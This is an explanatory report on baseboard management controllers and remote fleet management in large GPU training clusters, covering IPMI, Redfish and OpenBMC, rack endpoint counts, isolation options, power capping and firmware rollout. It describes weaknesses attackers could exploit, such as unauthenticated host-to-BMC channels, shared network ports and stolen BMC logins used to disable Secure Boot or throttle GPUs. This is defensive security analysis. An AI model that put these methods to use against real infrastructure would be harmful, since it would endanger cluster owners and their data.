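# Baseboard management controllers and remote fleet management in large GPU clusters

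## What a management controller does and what isolating a cluster means

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's main board that lets an operator monitor and control the server over a network. It has its own processor, memory, network access and firmware (software stored in a device's own chips). The BMC manages the host, meaning the server's own processors, memory, graphics processors (GPUs) and operating system. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that work separately from the host's operating system and firmware and allow remote control "even when the system is shut down".

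BMCs are common components of server-class computers, and management software built on them lets administrators manage many machines remotely (NSA, 2023). Large GPU clusters could hardly run without remote management. A company that trains AI models may have thousands of servers in a building with few staff, and some will be broken on any given day. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (August 2026) describes BMCs as essential to GPU infrastructure for this reason, and as an attractive target because they are so highly privileged.

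The owner of a cluster may want to cut it off from outside networks to protect the models inside, but BMCs exist so that people can reach machines remotely.

### One failed server

Suppose the operating system hangs on one server in a training cluster. The training job stalls because the other servers are waiting for that server's share of the work. The monitoring program on the host stops reporting, and the operator can't log in to the operating system. The BMC is still running, so the operator can use it in roughly the order given in Cisco's getting-started guide for the UCS C880A M8 rack server: sign in, check inventory and health, then try the console, the virtual media and the power control.

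The operator opens the BMC's address in a web browser on a management workstation and signs in with a BMC account, which is separate from any account on the host. The opening pages show an inventory of parts, the sensor readings (temperatures, voltages, fan speeds, power draw) and a log of events that the BMC has recorded on its own. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes an additional page on the DGX B300, a current GPU server, that lists each GPU's firmware version and the number of faulty memory pages it has retired. A failed fan or power supply would require a technician. If all the readings are normal, the fault is more likely to be in software.

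Next the operator opens the remote console, which carries the host's keyboard, video and mouse over the network. The last messages before the hang are still on the screen and point to a damaged file system. To repair it, the operator needs to start the host from something other than its own disk, so they attach a boot image, which is a file on the network that the BMC presents to the host as if it were a USB drive. The operator selects that drive as the boot device and power-cycles the host. The host starts from the image, and the operator repairs the file system through the console, detaches the image and restarts the host.

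A BMC login is valuable to a thief because they can use it without entering the building or typing a password for the host's operating system.

| Power that comes with the login | What the operator does with it | What a thief of the login could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensors, inventory and logs; erase logs | Rules out a hardware fault | Learn which machines and firmware versions the cluster has, and remove traces |
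| Use the host's keyboard, screen and text console | Reads the crash messages and types repairs | Type commands as if standing at the machine |
| Attach boot media and choose the boot device | Starts a repair system | Start a system of the thief's own choice |
| Switch power on and off, or reset | Restarts the hung host | Stop the host at any moment |
| Change the host's start-up settings | Corrects the boot order | Weaken the checks on what may start |
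| Replace firmware | Installs a corrected version | Install an altered or damaged one |
| Manage BMC accounts and network settings | Gives a colleague access | Create a spare account, or lock the staff out |

Not every account has all of these powers. IPMI, the older standard protocol for commanding a BMC, grades accounts by privilege, with Administrator at the top and Operator just below. These levels offer less protection than one would hope. *Lights Out*, security researcher HD Moore's slides on BMC security, compares the privilege levels that different products' firmware assigns to each command. Control of host power needed only Operator on 24 of the 25 products or versions compared. The host's text console needed only Callback, two levels below Operator, on 19 of 22. Moore notes that these are the levels written in the firmware, and that what a device enforces in practice must be measured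 separately. Even so, a low-privilege account may be able to open a console on the host.

Control of the BMC usually amounts to control of the host, though the host has some defences of its own. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security team took over a BMC and then used the remote console to get a command line on the host without any host credentials. This was easier because the disk was unencrypted and Secure Boot, a check that lets only signed software start, was off. NVIDIA points out that someone with the BMC can switch Secure Boot off through the host's settings unless a password protects them, and the team also confirmed that the BMC can disable it by writing to the chip that stores those settings. Encryption is a better defence, since an attacker who starts a foreign system on the host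 still cannot read the disk without the key. But a machine in the middle of a training run has its keys and data in working memory, where disk encryption does not protect them. It seems prudent to treat a BMC administrator's login as at least as sensitive as an administrator's login on the host.

### In-band, out-of-band and standby power

The repair above was out-of-band management because the operator worked through the BMC, without using the host's operating system or its production network, which carries the cluster's work. In-band management uses software running on the host's own operating system. It fails when the operating system fails, which is why the monitoring program stopped reporting.

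The IPMI specification (Intel, 2015) recommends combining IPMI with in-band tools, meaning management software that runs on the host, because an operating system can support more sophisticated control and error handling than a small controller can. Real clusters use both. For a rack of NVIDIA's GB300 systems, Lenovo lists the BMC for checking inventory, changing configuration and updating firmware, and nvidia-smi, a command-line tool on the host, for monitoring and managing the GPUs. An operator who loses the out-of-band path can therefore still monitor healthy machines but cannot revive a dead one remotely.

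A BMC can restart a dead server because it runs on a separate standby circuit, which the server's power supply feeds as soon as someone plugs the server in. The BMC boots before any of the host's firmware runs and is reachable over the network from then on. It stays up while the host starts, works, crashes and shuts down. According to Moore, only removing mains power stops it. Servers that staff have switched off therefore still contain running, networked computers, which anyone planning to isolate a cluster has to account for.

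The BMC also has its own storage, flash memory that holds its firmware, settings and accounts. Reinstalling the host's operating system, or even replacing the host's disks, leaves these unchanged. Operators can therefore still use the BMC to repair the host after the host fails, but after a break-in they have to clean the BMC as well as the host.

### IPMI, Redfish and OpenBMC

Server makers built management hardware before they agreed on how software should communicate with it. On 16 September 1998, Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell published version 1.0 of the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). Intel (1998) presented it as a common way to monitor temperatures, voltages, fans and power supplies, using hardware that keeps working when the main processor is down. The selling point was lower cost, since makers could swap management hardware without rewriting the software above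 it, and customers could spend less time diagnosing faults.

Later versions of IPMI added much of what now worries security people. Version 1.5 (February 2001) specified how to send IPMI commands over a local network or a modem, and how to control what a machine does when it next boots. It also let the BMC respond to events automatically, for instance by cutting the power when a certain alarm comes in. Version 2.0 (February 2004) added stronger authentication, encryption and a way to carry the host's text console over the network. Intel (2004) expected more than 160 companies to support it.

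IPMI's designers considered security, but on a friendly network. Jessie Frazelle writes in *Opening up the Baseboard Management Controller*, a 2019 column, that the design assumed separate and trusted control networks. Where that assumption fails, the protocol has known weaknesses, and no version 3.0 will fix them. Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) announced that the four companies planned no further updates and pointed customers to a newer standard. They had made that decision by March 2019, when Firmware Security's *IPMI Promoters* (2019) reproduced the same message.

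The newer standard is Redfish. DMTF, an industry body for management standards, released version 1.0 on 4 August 2015. The companies leading the work included Dell, HP, Intel, Lenovo, Microsoft and Supermicro. A program that uses Redfish sends the BMC ordinary web requests and gets back JSON, a structured text format that most programmers already know. DMTF (2015) argued that large sites had moved to great numbers of simple servers and needed to manage them with the scripting tools they already used. Data Center Knowledge called the old protocol obsolete and a product of the days when 8-bit microcontrollers managed servers.

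Obsolete protocols can last a long time in hardware. In January 2021, *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI*, a long-running web page on IPMI security, noted that Redfish had arrived as a potential successor and that IPMI was "still in every server". NVIDIA's menu for the DGX B300 still has an IPMI event log. An owner who manages a cluster entirely through Redfish may still have thousands of controllers that also respond to IPMI, unless somebody has turned it off.

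OpenBMC is firmware, the software that runs on a BMC and carries out the commands sent through protocols like IPMI and Redfish. For most of the history of BMCs this software was proprietary, so customers couldn't inspect or fix it. Facebook started an open-source replacement in 2014, and IBM and Rackspace started another in 2015. Both projects were called OpenBMC, and they later merged. In March 2018 the project moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, with code from IBM and support from Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft.

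Scale was part of the reason. Zemlin (2018), in *OpenBMC Project Community Comes Together at The Linux Foundation*, explains that a fault which shows up across a cloud company's fleet is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and that engineers who have the source code can find it faster. He adds that open firmware lets companies replace older security models that have known holes with their own. Frazelle welcomed the project but objected that OpenBMC is harder to debug and audit because it consists of many separate services, a design that lets each vendor add its own. Open code lets a cluster's owner check what runs on the controllers, though someone still has to do that work.

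### What an attacker wants from a training cluster

An attacker who reaches the BMCs of a training cluster could have three quite different aims.

One is a copy of the model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Whoever has them can run the model elsewhere without paying for the training. To steal them, an attacker has to move a large amount of data out of the cluster. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to send over a link of one gigabit per second and about six months over a link limited to one megabit per second. The bandwidth of any connection out of the cluster therefore matters a good deal, as well as whether one exists.

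An attacker may also aim to tamper with training by changing the data, code or weights so that the model performs worse or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The NSA's list of BMC abuses includes manipulating data on any storage attached to the server, which would be one way to do this. The attacker needs a way into the cluster but does not need to send any data out. The way in can be indirect, such as a doctored firmware file that staff install themselves.

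An attacker's crudest aim is to stop the machines, which again requires only a way in. NSA also warns that attackers can use BMCs to spread disruptive instructions across a network, and in a cluster every controller can cut the power to its host. The owner loses hours or days in a mass shutdown, but could lose far more if the firmware is damaged so badly that the servers no longer start, since somebody would have to repair or replace parts machine by machine.

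### Three degrees of isolation

People use "isolated" and "air-gapped" to mean different things. Here, an isolated cluster is one with no ordinary two-way network connection to the outside. There are three degrees of isolation.

- No connection at all. People carry data across the boundary by hand, on drives or discs.
- A one-way gateway, also known as a data diode: a link whose hardware lets data pass in one direction only, for example an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An inward gateway can deliver firmware and cannot carry weights out. An outward gateway can deliver health readings and cannot carry commands in, but unless something limits what it sends, weights can leave by it too.
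- A filtered two-way connection. Data passes both ways, and software at the boundary admits only certain senders and kinds of message. Its protection depends on that software having no serious flaw and on the people who write its rules.

All three degrees describe the boundary between the cluster and the outside world. Inside that boundary, the BMCs still need a management network to connect them to the servers that command them. Traffic on this network has to run both ways, because the IPMI specification defines its messages as requests and responses, and a Redfish command is a web request that requires a reply. A data diode passes traffic in only one direction, so nobody can log in to a BMC through one. Under the two stricter degrees, the software that commands the controllers and the people who operate it therefore have to be inside the boundary.

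That does not make the stricter degrees of isolation impossible. It narrows the problem to what fleet management normally exchanges with the outside: incoming firmware and boot images, outgoing health data and fault reports for manufacturers, and remote access for engineers who need to restart a server from home at night. The central question is which of the three degrees preserves enough of these exchanges to keep thousands of GPU servers running, and whether the connections they require would give an attacker back the access that isolation removed.

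## The controllers and connections inside a GPU server and rack

A GPU cluster contains far more management controllers than servers, because its network cards, switches and power supplies have controllers too. This section starts with the host BMC because it is the best documented and the others broadly resemble it.

### The BMC chip

A BMC is usually a system-on-chip, a single chip that combines a processor with the circuits for networking, video and USB. A common example is the AST2500 from ASPEED, a Taiwanese chip company. The BMC has flash storage and its own DRAM, where its software runs. The software is usually Linux, but HPE's BMC, the iLO, runs a specialist real-time operating system from a single 24-megabyte image.

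BMCs from different server makers can have very similar chips and low-level code. Moore booted six firmware images from four vendors on one software model of the AST2600, a later ASPEED chip. A fault in the chip or its low-level code is therefore likely to appear in several makers' servers.

### Connections to the host and its parts

The chip needs so many connections because it replaces the keyboard, screen and boot disk that a technician would otherwise carry to the machine.

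| Connection | What it carries | Direction of control |
|---|---|---|
| Host interface (usually KCS) | IPMI commands from the host's operating system, and the replies | Host to BMC |
| Network link inside the chassis | Network traffic between the operating system and the BMC, without a switch in between | Host to BMC |
| USB | Virtual keyboard, mouse and disks | BMC to host |
| Video, over PCIe | The picture on the host's screen | None (the picture goes from host to BMC) |
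| Memory access, over PCIe | Reads and writes of memory | Either way, depending on the product |
| Low-speed buses | Temperatures, inventory data, fan and power settings | BMC to parts |

Moore compared the main buses between the host and the BMC and found that neither end authenticates the other on any of them. The network link inside the chassis is a partial exception, since the BMC can require the same login there as it does for connections from outside.

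Through the keyboard controller style (KCS) interface, software on the host writes an IPMI command into a few bytes of storage that the BMC can read, and the BMC answers the same way. On boards with Intel-style processors, the bytes travel over a slow bus called LPC or its replacement, eSPI. Arm-based servers may use other wiring for the same messages. KCS helps when a new machine's BMC has no network address yet, because an administrator can set one from the operating system. But KCS has no login, and OpenBMC runs every command that arrives this way with Administrator privilege, including commands that add accounts and set passwords. HPE's iLO has a comparable feature, a channel that accepts Redfish requests from the host without a session.

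This design is defensible as far as the host itself is concerned, because someone with administrator rights there can already do most of what the BMC could do to it. But the BMC is also on the management network, which the host's operating system normally can't reach, so unrestricted access to the BMC may give a compromised host a way onto that network. Lenovo's BMC firmware lets the owner set the privilege level of the channel, and OpenBMC has an optional filter that admits only listed commands. Kerner, who reported on Moore's DEF CON talk for Network World, recommends turning KCS off where nobody needs it.

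The BMC can control the host through USB because the host accepts its virtual keyboard, mouse and drives as if a person had plugged them in. On Dell servers, the BMC also supplies code that the host runs as part of normal operation. At start-up, the BMC offers the host's firmware a set of virtual disks, and the host runs privileged maintenance software from them before any operating system loads.

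The BMC chip includes a simple graphics adapter on PCIe, the fast bus that also connects network cards and many GPUs. The remote console gets its picture from this adapter. Some BMCs can also reach the host's memory over PCIe. HPE's iLO 4 does this through a 16-megabyte window, which requires no login and no software on the host, and the host's operating system can't detect it. In 2019, the researchers Czarny, Gazet and Guinet used this access to read the keys of NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware, from a locked machine. Moore's evidence of this access covers only HPE's iLO 4 and Dell's iDRAC, so other BMCs may not have it. Some ASPEED chips also let the host read and write the BMC's memory unless the firmware blocks it.

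The low-speed buses connect the BMC to sensors, fans, power supplies and GPUs. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) describes how the company's engineers added GPUs to servers it already owned. They found a line from the BMC that ran over SMBus, a simple two-wire bus, through a switching chip to the GPU's slot. Over this line the BMC could read the GPU's temperature sensor and a small memory chip with its inventory data. The temperature then went into the formula by which the BMC sets fan speed:

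u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

Here u is the control output to the fans, e is the gap between the measured temperature and the target, and the three K values are constants. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. A fully loaded GPU stayed above 95°C even with the existing fans pointed straight at it. Adding a fan brought it down to 65°C, and the engineers then tuned the constants by hand to hold that temperature without running the fans at full speed.

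Cooling therefore depends on a reading sent over a wire without authentication. OpenBMC recognises a part by comparing the product data in its memory chip with a configuration file, so any part with the right text will match. Network cards, power supplies and GPU boards exchange data with the BMC in a message format called MCTP, and Moore reports the same weakness there, because the BMC trusts any device on the bus. The BMC would therefore also trust a counterfeit or second-hand card.

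### Dedicated and shared network ports

The AST2500 can reach the network through a dedicated or a shared port, depending on the board's design. With a dedicated port, the BMC has its own socket, cable and switch port, so the network staff can write separate rules for it. With a shared port, the BMC sends its traffic through the host's network card over an internal link called NC-SI. The card identifies the BMC's traffic by hardware address and by VLAN, a label that divides one physical network into several logical ones. The server and the BMC then share one cable and one switch port, and whoever wrote the access rules for that port probably wrote them for the server rather than the BMC.

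Staff may give a BMC on a shared port a fixed address on a management VLAN. If the BMC's settings later reset or fail a checksum, according to Kerner, it can obtain a new address by DHCP, the service that assigns addresses automatically, on whatever network the port is plugged into. If that is the production network, the BMC becomes reachable from it. Staff have little reason to check, because the host keeps working.

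According to Moore, an Administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines can switch the BMC between dedicated and shared mode with an IPMI command, and on Huawei machines an Operator account is enough. A cable in the dedicated socket therefore does not prove that the shared path is off. Staff would have to keep checking the setting on every machine.

NVIDIA's GB200 rack uses a dedicated port for the BMC. NVIDIA's *Networking* shows that port on the management network and lists the ordinary one-gigabit port as not connected.

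### What a GPU system adds

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack that connects 72 GPUs so closely that they work as one. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists 18 compute trays, nine NVLink switch trays and eight power shelves in the rack. Each compute tray is a server with two CPUs and four GPUs, and the switch trays carry traffic between the GPUs. The trays and power shelves all have management controllers.

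A GB200 compute tray has at least two kinds of management controller. NVIDIA's firmware list has separate bundles for the tray's BMC and its HMC, which manages the GPU board. The HMC does not appear in NVIDIA's sample list of network addresses, which suggests that operators reach it through the BMC. An inventory that only scans the network would miss it.

The DPUs also have BMCs. A GB200 tray has two of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPUs, and a tray of its successor, the GB300, has one. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes a GB300 design in which the DPU's own processor controls the network hardware and runs a virtual switch that handles all traffic before the DPU delivers it to the host. Whoever controls the DPU can therefore interfere with this traffic without touching the host. The DPU's BMC has its own one-gigabit management port and an external root of trust, a protected component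 that checks the BMC's firmware. Checking the firmware does not verify who is sending the BMC commands.

A switch tray is a small computer with its own start-up firmware, operating system and BMC. It has one management port for the BMC and two for the operating system. Each power shelf holds six 5.5-kilowatt power supplies and a controller with its own network port. The shelves feed the whole rack, so their controllers affect more than one server. A GB300 rack draws up to 142 kilowatts, and each of its eight shelves can supply 33 kilowatts. By this calculation, the rack could lose up to three shelves and keep running at full load.

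### Counting the endpoints

A management endpoint here means anything with its own address on the management network. NVIDIA publishes sample files for loading a rack into its management software, and the entries for each type of device in NVIDIA's *Automated Rack Import Process* give this count for a GB200 rack:

| Device | Number in the rack | Management addresses on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
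| Compute tray | 18 | 3 (host BMC and, it appears, two BlueField-3 DPUs) | 54 |
| NVLink switch tray | 9 | 3 (BMC and two for the operating system) | 27 |
| Power shelf | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Whole rack | | | 89 |

Two of the three addresses on a switch tray lead to the same operating system, so there are fewer controllers than addresses. The total is 71 controllers (54 + 9 + 8). The HMCs add at least 18 more if every tray has one.

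For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs:

- 100,000 ÷ 72 = 1,388.9, so the cluster needs 1,389 racks.
- 1,389 × 89 = 123,621 management addresses.
- 1,389 × 71 = 98,619 controllers with an address, of which 25,002 are host BMCs.

This assumes that every rack is a GB200 with eight power shelves and that every management port is cabled. It also assumes that the design repeats, although NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* covers at most 64 blocks of 1,152 GPUs, or 73,728 GPUs.

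The count includes only those three types of device. Two management switches per rack would add 2,778 devices. The largest GB200 layout in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* uses 1,040 InfiniBand switches to connect 9,216 GPUs across racks, and the same ratio would add about 11,300 switches for 100,000 GPUs. Storage, control servers and cooling equipment would add more devices.

Lenovo's *Rack front view* allows either six or eight power shelves, and six would reduce the rack to 87 addresses. NVIDIA's figures for compute trays are inconsistent. Its *Network Logical Architecture* specifies three management links for a GB300 tray, although that tray has only one BlueField-3. The third may be a debugging port, which Lenovo lists on its version of the tray. *Data Center Architecture* gives each tray of either system a single management link, which would mean 53 addresses per rack and about 74,000 in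 the cluster.

Rack-scale systems have more management endpoints per GPU than ordinary servers. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a design for the DGX B300, an ordinary server with eight GPUs, that connects the host BMC and the BMCs of two BlueField cards to the management network. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 of these servers, with 37,500 BMCs in total. The rack-scale GB200 has a host BMC for every four GPUs, and its switch trays and power shelves add more endpoints. A reasonable estimate for a GB200 cluster is about one management endpoint per GPU, plus or minus 25%.

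### The physical management network

In NVIDIA's GB300 reference design, a plan published for customers to copy, each rack has two SN2201 switches for management. Each switch has 48 ports of one gigabit per second for the controllers and four ports of 100 gigabits per second, two of which connect it to the core of the network. Together the switches have 96 of the slower ports, which would be enough for the 89 endpoints of a GB200 rack, with seven to spare.

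The switches inside a GB300 rack draw their power from the same metal bar as the servers. An operator who turned off every power shelf in the rack would presumably also cut power to the management switches, and so lose the normal way to turn the shelves back on.

A one-gigabit-per-second management port is slow compared with the links that carry training traffic, but it could still transfer out a trillion-parameter model within a working day. A BMC's modest processor may not sustain that rate, but nobody should rely on this as a safeguard.

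According to NVIDIA's component list, the management network connects devices that "should be physically isolated from system users". In the GB200 design, the network is physically separate only near the rack. Further up, according to NVIDIA, management traffic travels as a VXLAN through switches that also carry storage and in-band traffic. A VXLAN wraps one network's traffic in labelled packets so that it can share cables and switches with other networks. This keeps ordinary users away from the BMCs as long as every shared switch has the right configuration and sound software. An error in either could connect the networks without any change to the cabling.

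The management network also connects to other networks at the head node and the customer edge. The head node is the server that runs NVIDIA's cluster management software. It connects to the management network and to either the company network or, "if allowed", the internet, according to NVIDIA's networking page. At the customer edge, the cluster joins the customer's network over at least two links of 100 gigabits per second. By default, the cluster announces routes to its management network there, so the customer's routers can direct traffic to the BMCs. The building management system, which runs the building's cooling and power, connects at the same edge. A firewall can still block traffic to the BMCs, but if an owner copies the design unchanged, filtering is the only barrier between them and the office network.

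Other designs appear to separate out-of-band management more. Cisco and NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* both list it as one of three fabrics for the GB300, and NVIDIA calls all three physical. However, NVIDIA's port counts for the GB300's storage and in-band network reserve four to eight ports for management uplinks, so the two networks are still connected. At least one product in the next generation keeps the shared arrangement, as NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the DGX Rubin NVL8 describes the out-of-band network as a segment of the main Ethernet fabric.

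An owner who wants an isolated cluster can configure the network not to announce the management routes, but moving management traffic off the shared switches requires more hardware. NVIDIA's GB300 design suggests a separate layer of switches, at 25 or 100 gigabits per second, to collect the uplinks of a large management network. With two management switches per rack and two uplinks on each, a cluster of 1,389 racks would have 5,556 uplinks. The extra switches would add real expense, but little compared with the about 11,000 switches the cluster would need for training traffic.

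## How software manages power, firmware and health across thousands of servers

An operator can repair a single server through its BMC using a web browser. In a large cluster, the operator uses fleet management software, which keeps a record of every machine, stores the BMC logins and runs long sequences of steps on many servers at once. Ironic and Mission Control are two such systems with useful public documentation. Ironic manages physical servers as part of OpenStack, an open-source project for running clouds. Mission Control is NVIDIA's software for running GPU clusters, and it works with the company's cluster manager, Base Command Manager.

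### The life of a server

OpenStack's *Bare Metal State Machine* lists the fixed set of states that a server in Ironic can be in. A new server starts in the "enroll" state, where Ironic has a record of it but can't yet manage it. An administrator or a discovery program adds the BMC's address and login, Ironic signs in to check that they work, and the server becomes "manageable". Discovery can be automatic. In *Node lifecycle*, the French cloud company OVHcloud describes a system where discovery starts once staff have racked and booted a server.

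A new controller may still have its factory password. NVIDIA tells owners of its BlueField DPUs to sign in to the card's BMC first and change the "global default password". Until they do, anyone who has read the manual and can reach the management network can sign in too. The change is easy to automate. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* shows how to set a new administrator password on a DGX B300 with a single web request. Software can therefore give each controller its own password, but it then has to store thousands of them.

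Before a server takes any work, Ironic cleans it, which means wiping it and putting it into a known configuration. Some cleaning steps run out-of-band through the BMC. To run the others, Ironic restarts the host into a ramdisk, a small operating system that loads over the network and runs entirely from memory. During installation, the BMC selects the boot device and switches the power, and the ramdisk writes the new operating system to disk. The server is then "active", and Ironic may continue to collect its power state and sensor readings through the BMC.

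Mission Control covers more of what happens when an active server develops a fault. NVIDIA's administration guide for it covers health checks, leak detection, a repair workflow, and a separate workflow for machines that return after the manufacturer has replaced a part. It also covers adding servers to and removing them from Slurm and Run:ai, two programs that assign jobs to servers. A server should be removed from the job queue before any repair. A BMC cannot reliably detect whether its host is running a training job, so a repair program that uses the power control without this step may destroy hours of work.

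A repaired server has to pass tests before it returns to the queue. NVIDIA describes automated baseline tests that run on one or more racks. They check firmware versions, then run HPL (a standard test of arithmetic speed), NCCL (communication between GPUs) and a Nemotron language model. A BMC can't do this testing, because a GPU with normal temperature and voltage readings may still compute slowly or drop data under load.

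| Stage | Work through the BMC | Work through software on the host or a ramdisk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Test the login, read the inventory | Inspect disks and network cards in more detail |
| Credentials | Set a new password | None needed |
| Installation | Choose the boot device, switch the power | Write the operating system to disk |
| Monitoring | Read temperatures, power and hardware events | Watch GPU errors and job speed |
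| Removal from the queue | None | Stop new jobs, move or finish the current one |
| Repair | Restart, update firmware, open the console | Run diagnostic tests |
| Return to service | Confirm firmware versions | Run benchmarks, then accept jobs again |

The table simplifies, since many products allow either route for several of these steps.

### Power: on, off and capped

A Redfish client can ask for a graceful shutdown, in which the operating system closes its files first, or force the power off. A hung host won't respond to the graceful request, so the software waits for a set time and then forces the power off.

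Switching many servers at once also affects the building's electrical supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs in a 150-megawatt data centre. GPUs in a training job pause together to exchange data, and the resulting swings in demand were large enough to threaten the power equipment and the grid's stability. Meta's engineers smoothed the swings by running dummy calculations during the pauses. Switching off every host at once would presumably cause a larger drop, so it makes sense for fleet software to switch servers in groups and to require a second person's approval for commands that affect very many servers.

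Power caps let an owner install more GPUs than the building could supply at full power. Meta's planners found that a 150-megawatt budget would support 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts each, or 86,000 at 960 watts. The second option gave about 11% more total computing, because each GPU lost little speed at the lower limit. They later raised the limit to 1,020 watts after measuring real consumption. An owner who leaves less spare power depends more on being able to lower the caps quickly when demand rises.

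According to NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, a GPU's power limit has three sources: the GPU's own firmware, the nvidia-smi tool on the host, and an out-of-band channel. The most restrictive limit applies. Someone who controls the BMC can therefore slow the GPU without touching the host, and someone who controls only the host can't lift that cap. NVIDIA's sample output shows a minimum limit of 200 watts for a GPU whose default is 700. Ardestani and colleagues point out that in synchronous training, the slowest GPU limits the speed of the whole job. Someone who stole one BMC login could thus slow a large training run, and the staff might well suspect a cooling fault first.

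The best-known figures for the speed of out-of-band capping come from *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), a study of Microsoft Azure servers with eight A100 GPUs, a generation now several years old. Azure couldn't use the fast controls on the host because its customers' virtual machines had direct control of the GPUs, so a power manager had to send commands through the BMC to each GPU. The researchers called the out-of-band interfaces "slow and unreliable". A power or frequency cap sent this way took up to 40 seconds to take effect, but the backup units can carry the overload for only 10 seconds if part of the power supply fails.

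A second control, the power brake, slows the GPUs almost to a halt. It takes 5 seconds, and detecting the overload takes another 3 to 5, so it only just meets the deadline. Patel and colleagues therefore designed their system to start capping low-priority work early, when a row of racks reaches 80% of its power budget, and to cap further at 89%. The second threshold leaves room for the largest rise they had seen in 40 seconds on Azure's inference clusters, which run trained models for users. In simulation, this allowed 30% more servers without triggering the brake. Training clusters were much less suitable because their demand could jump by 37.5% of capacity within 2 seconds, too fast for a control that takes 40 seconds.

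Newer figures look better, but they measure different things. Lenovo's *GPU OAM power capping settings (trained technician only)* tells technicians to wait 30 to 50 seconds after setting a cap through the BMC before reading it back, which fits Azure's figure of 40 seconds. NVIDIA's *Inference power pilot*, a guide to testing power software on GB200 and GB300 racks, sets a target of under 0.8 seconds for 99% of reads and writes to a BMC. That target can't be compared directly with Azure's figure, because a BMC may accept a command well before the GPU's power consumption falls. At Meta, hosts receive and apply a new GPU limit in less than a second, but Ardestani and colleagues do not say that those commands pass through BMCs.

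| Operation | Time | Hardware | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or frequency cap through the BMC | Up to 40 s | A100 servers | Azure's figure, 2023 |
| Power brake through the BMC | 5 s | A100 servers | Azure's figure, 2023 |
| Wait before reading back a cap | 30 to 50 s | A Lenovo server with four GPUs | Manufacturer's instruction |
| Read or write to the BMC | Under 0.8 s in 99% of cases | GB200 and GB300 | Manufacturer's target |
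| New GPU limit sent to the host and applied | Under 1 s | GB200 | Meta's production system, 2026 |

*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) also states that in-band power capping takes far less than 40 seconds on the B200, but it leaves measuring how quickly its own controller recovers power to later work.

An AI company that runs only its own jobs can cap GPU power through the host, which a cloud provider with untrusted customers often can't do. Meta's controller reads power every second and averages the readings over seven seconds, which is fast enough because a main switchboard can carry a 20% overload for about 45 seconds. When a piece of power equipment reaches 97% of its limit, the controller lowers the limits of the GPUs it supplies, starting with the lowest-ranked jobs. Each host also returns to a safe limit if it stops receiving a regular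 signal from the controller. An attacker who only silenced the controller would slow Meta's jobs somewhat but shouldn't be able to trip the breakers that way. The same arrangement would suit an isolated cluster, with a cap through the BMC as a backstop in case someone tampers with the host.

### Firmware: trial, batches and rollback

Firmware updates are riskier than power caps because a bad update can leave a server unable to start. A GPU server has firmware in its BMC, motherboard, GPUs, network cards and drives, and not all of it is updated the same way. Cisco provides an out-of-band upgrade script for its UCS C880A M8, but its guide covers firmware for host adapters and storage separately.

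Operators update components in the order given in the manufacturer's release notes. The BMC often comes first, because it installs much of the other firmware and may need its own update before it can accept those files. The motherboard and GPU firmware follow, and usually take effect when the host restarts. Switch updates need to be scheduled separately, because restarting a switch interrupts otherwise healthy servers.

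A careful rollout starts with a small trial group that includes every hardware model in the cluster. These servers run real jobs on the new firmware for a day or more. Then the software works through the rest in batches, and for each server it:

1. removes the server from the job queue and records its current firmware versions;
2. sends the new file to the BMC and follows the task until it finishes;
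3. restarts whatever needs restarting and reads the versions again;
4. runs the health tests, then returns the server to the queue or sets it aside for repair.

If too many servers in a batch fail, the software stops before starting the next batch. Staff can then reinstall the previous version on servers that still respond. The update command on NVIDIA's switch BMCs ignores version numbers, which makes it easy to undo a bad release but also lets anyone with the login reinstall an old version with a known security flaw.

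The worst time to lose power during a firmware update is while the firmware is being written. OpenStack warns Ironic's users to check the remote console before aborting a maintenance operation, because aborting may power-cycle the server, interrupt an update and cause "irreversible damage to the hardware". At fleet scale, the update and repair programs have to share a record of which servers are busy. Otherwise, the repair program may restart a server that has stopped responding halfway through an update.

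Take a cluster of 10,000 servers, with illustrative inputs throughout. If the software updates 500 servers at a time and each batch takes 30 minutes, the rollout takes:

- 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 batches
- 20 × 30 minutes = 10 hours

If 0.5% of the updates leave a server in a state that software can't fix, 50 machines need a technician. At an hour per machine, four technicians would need twelve and a half hours, which is longer than the rollout. An isolated cluster needs the technicians and spare parts on site.

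A small trial group won't reliably reveal a failure rate as low as 0.5%. The chance that 50 trial servers all update successfully is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the owner would need a trial group of about 600. Fifty servers are enough to catch a serious fault, since a version that broke 10% of machines would have a more than 99% chance of breaking at least one of them. The rule for stopping between batches has to catch failure rates between these two. At the 0.5% rate, a batch of 500 would have 2.5 failures on average, and ten or more would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 batches, so ten failures would be a good reason to stop.

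Updating servers in batches works poorly for a training job that uses the whole cluster. If the job can't run with 500 servers missing, it stops for all ten hours and the owner loses 100,000 server-hours, even though each server is out of service for only half an hour, or 5,000 server-hours in total. Updating every server at once would cut the loss to 5,000 server-hours, but would risk spreading a fault to the entire cluster before anyone notices. Keeping 5% of the servers as spares, or running a thorough trial and then updating during a planned stop, seems a better compromise.

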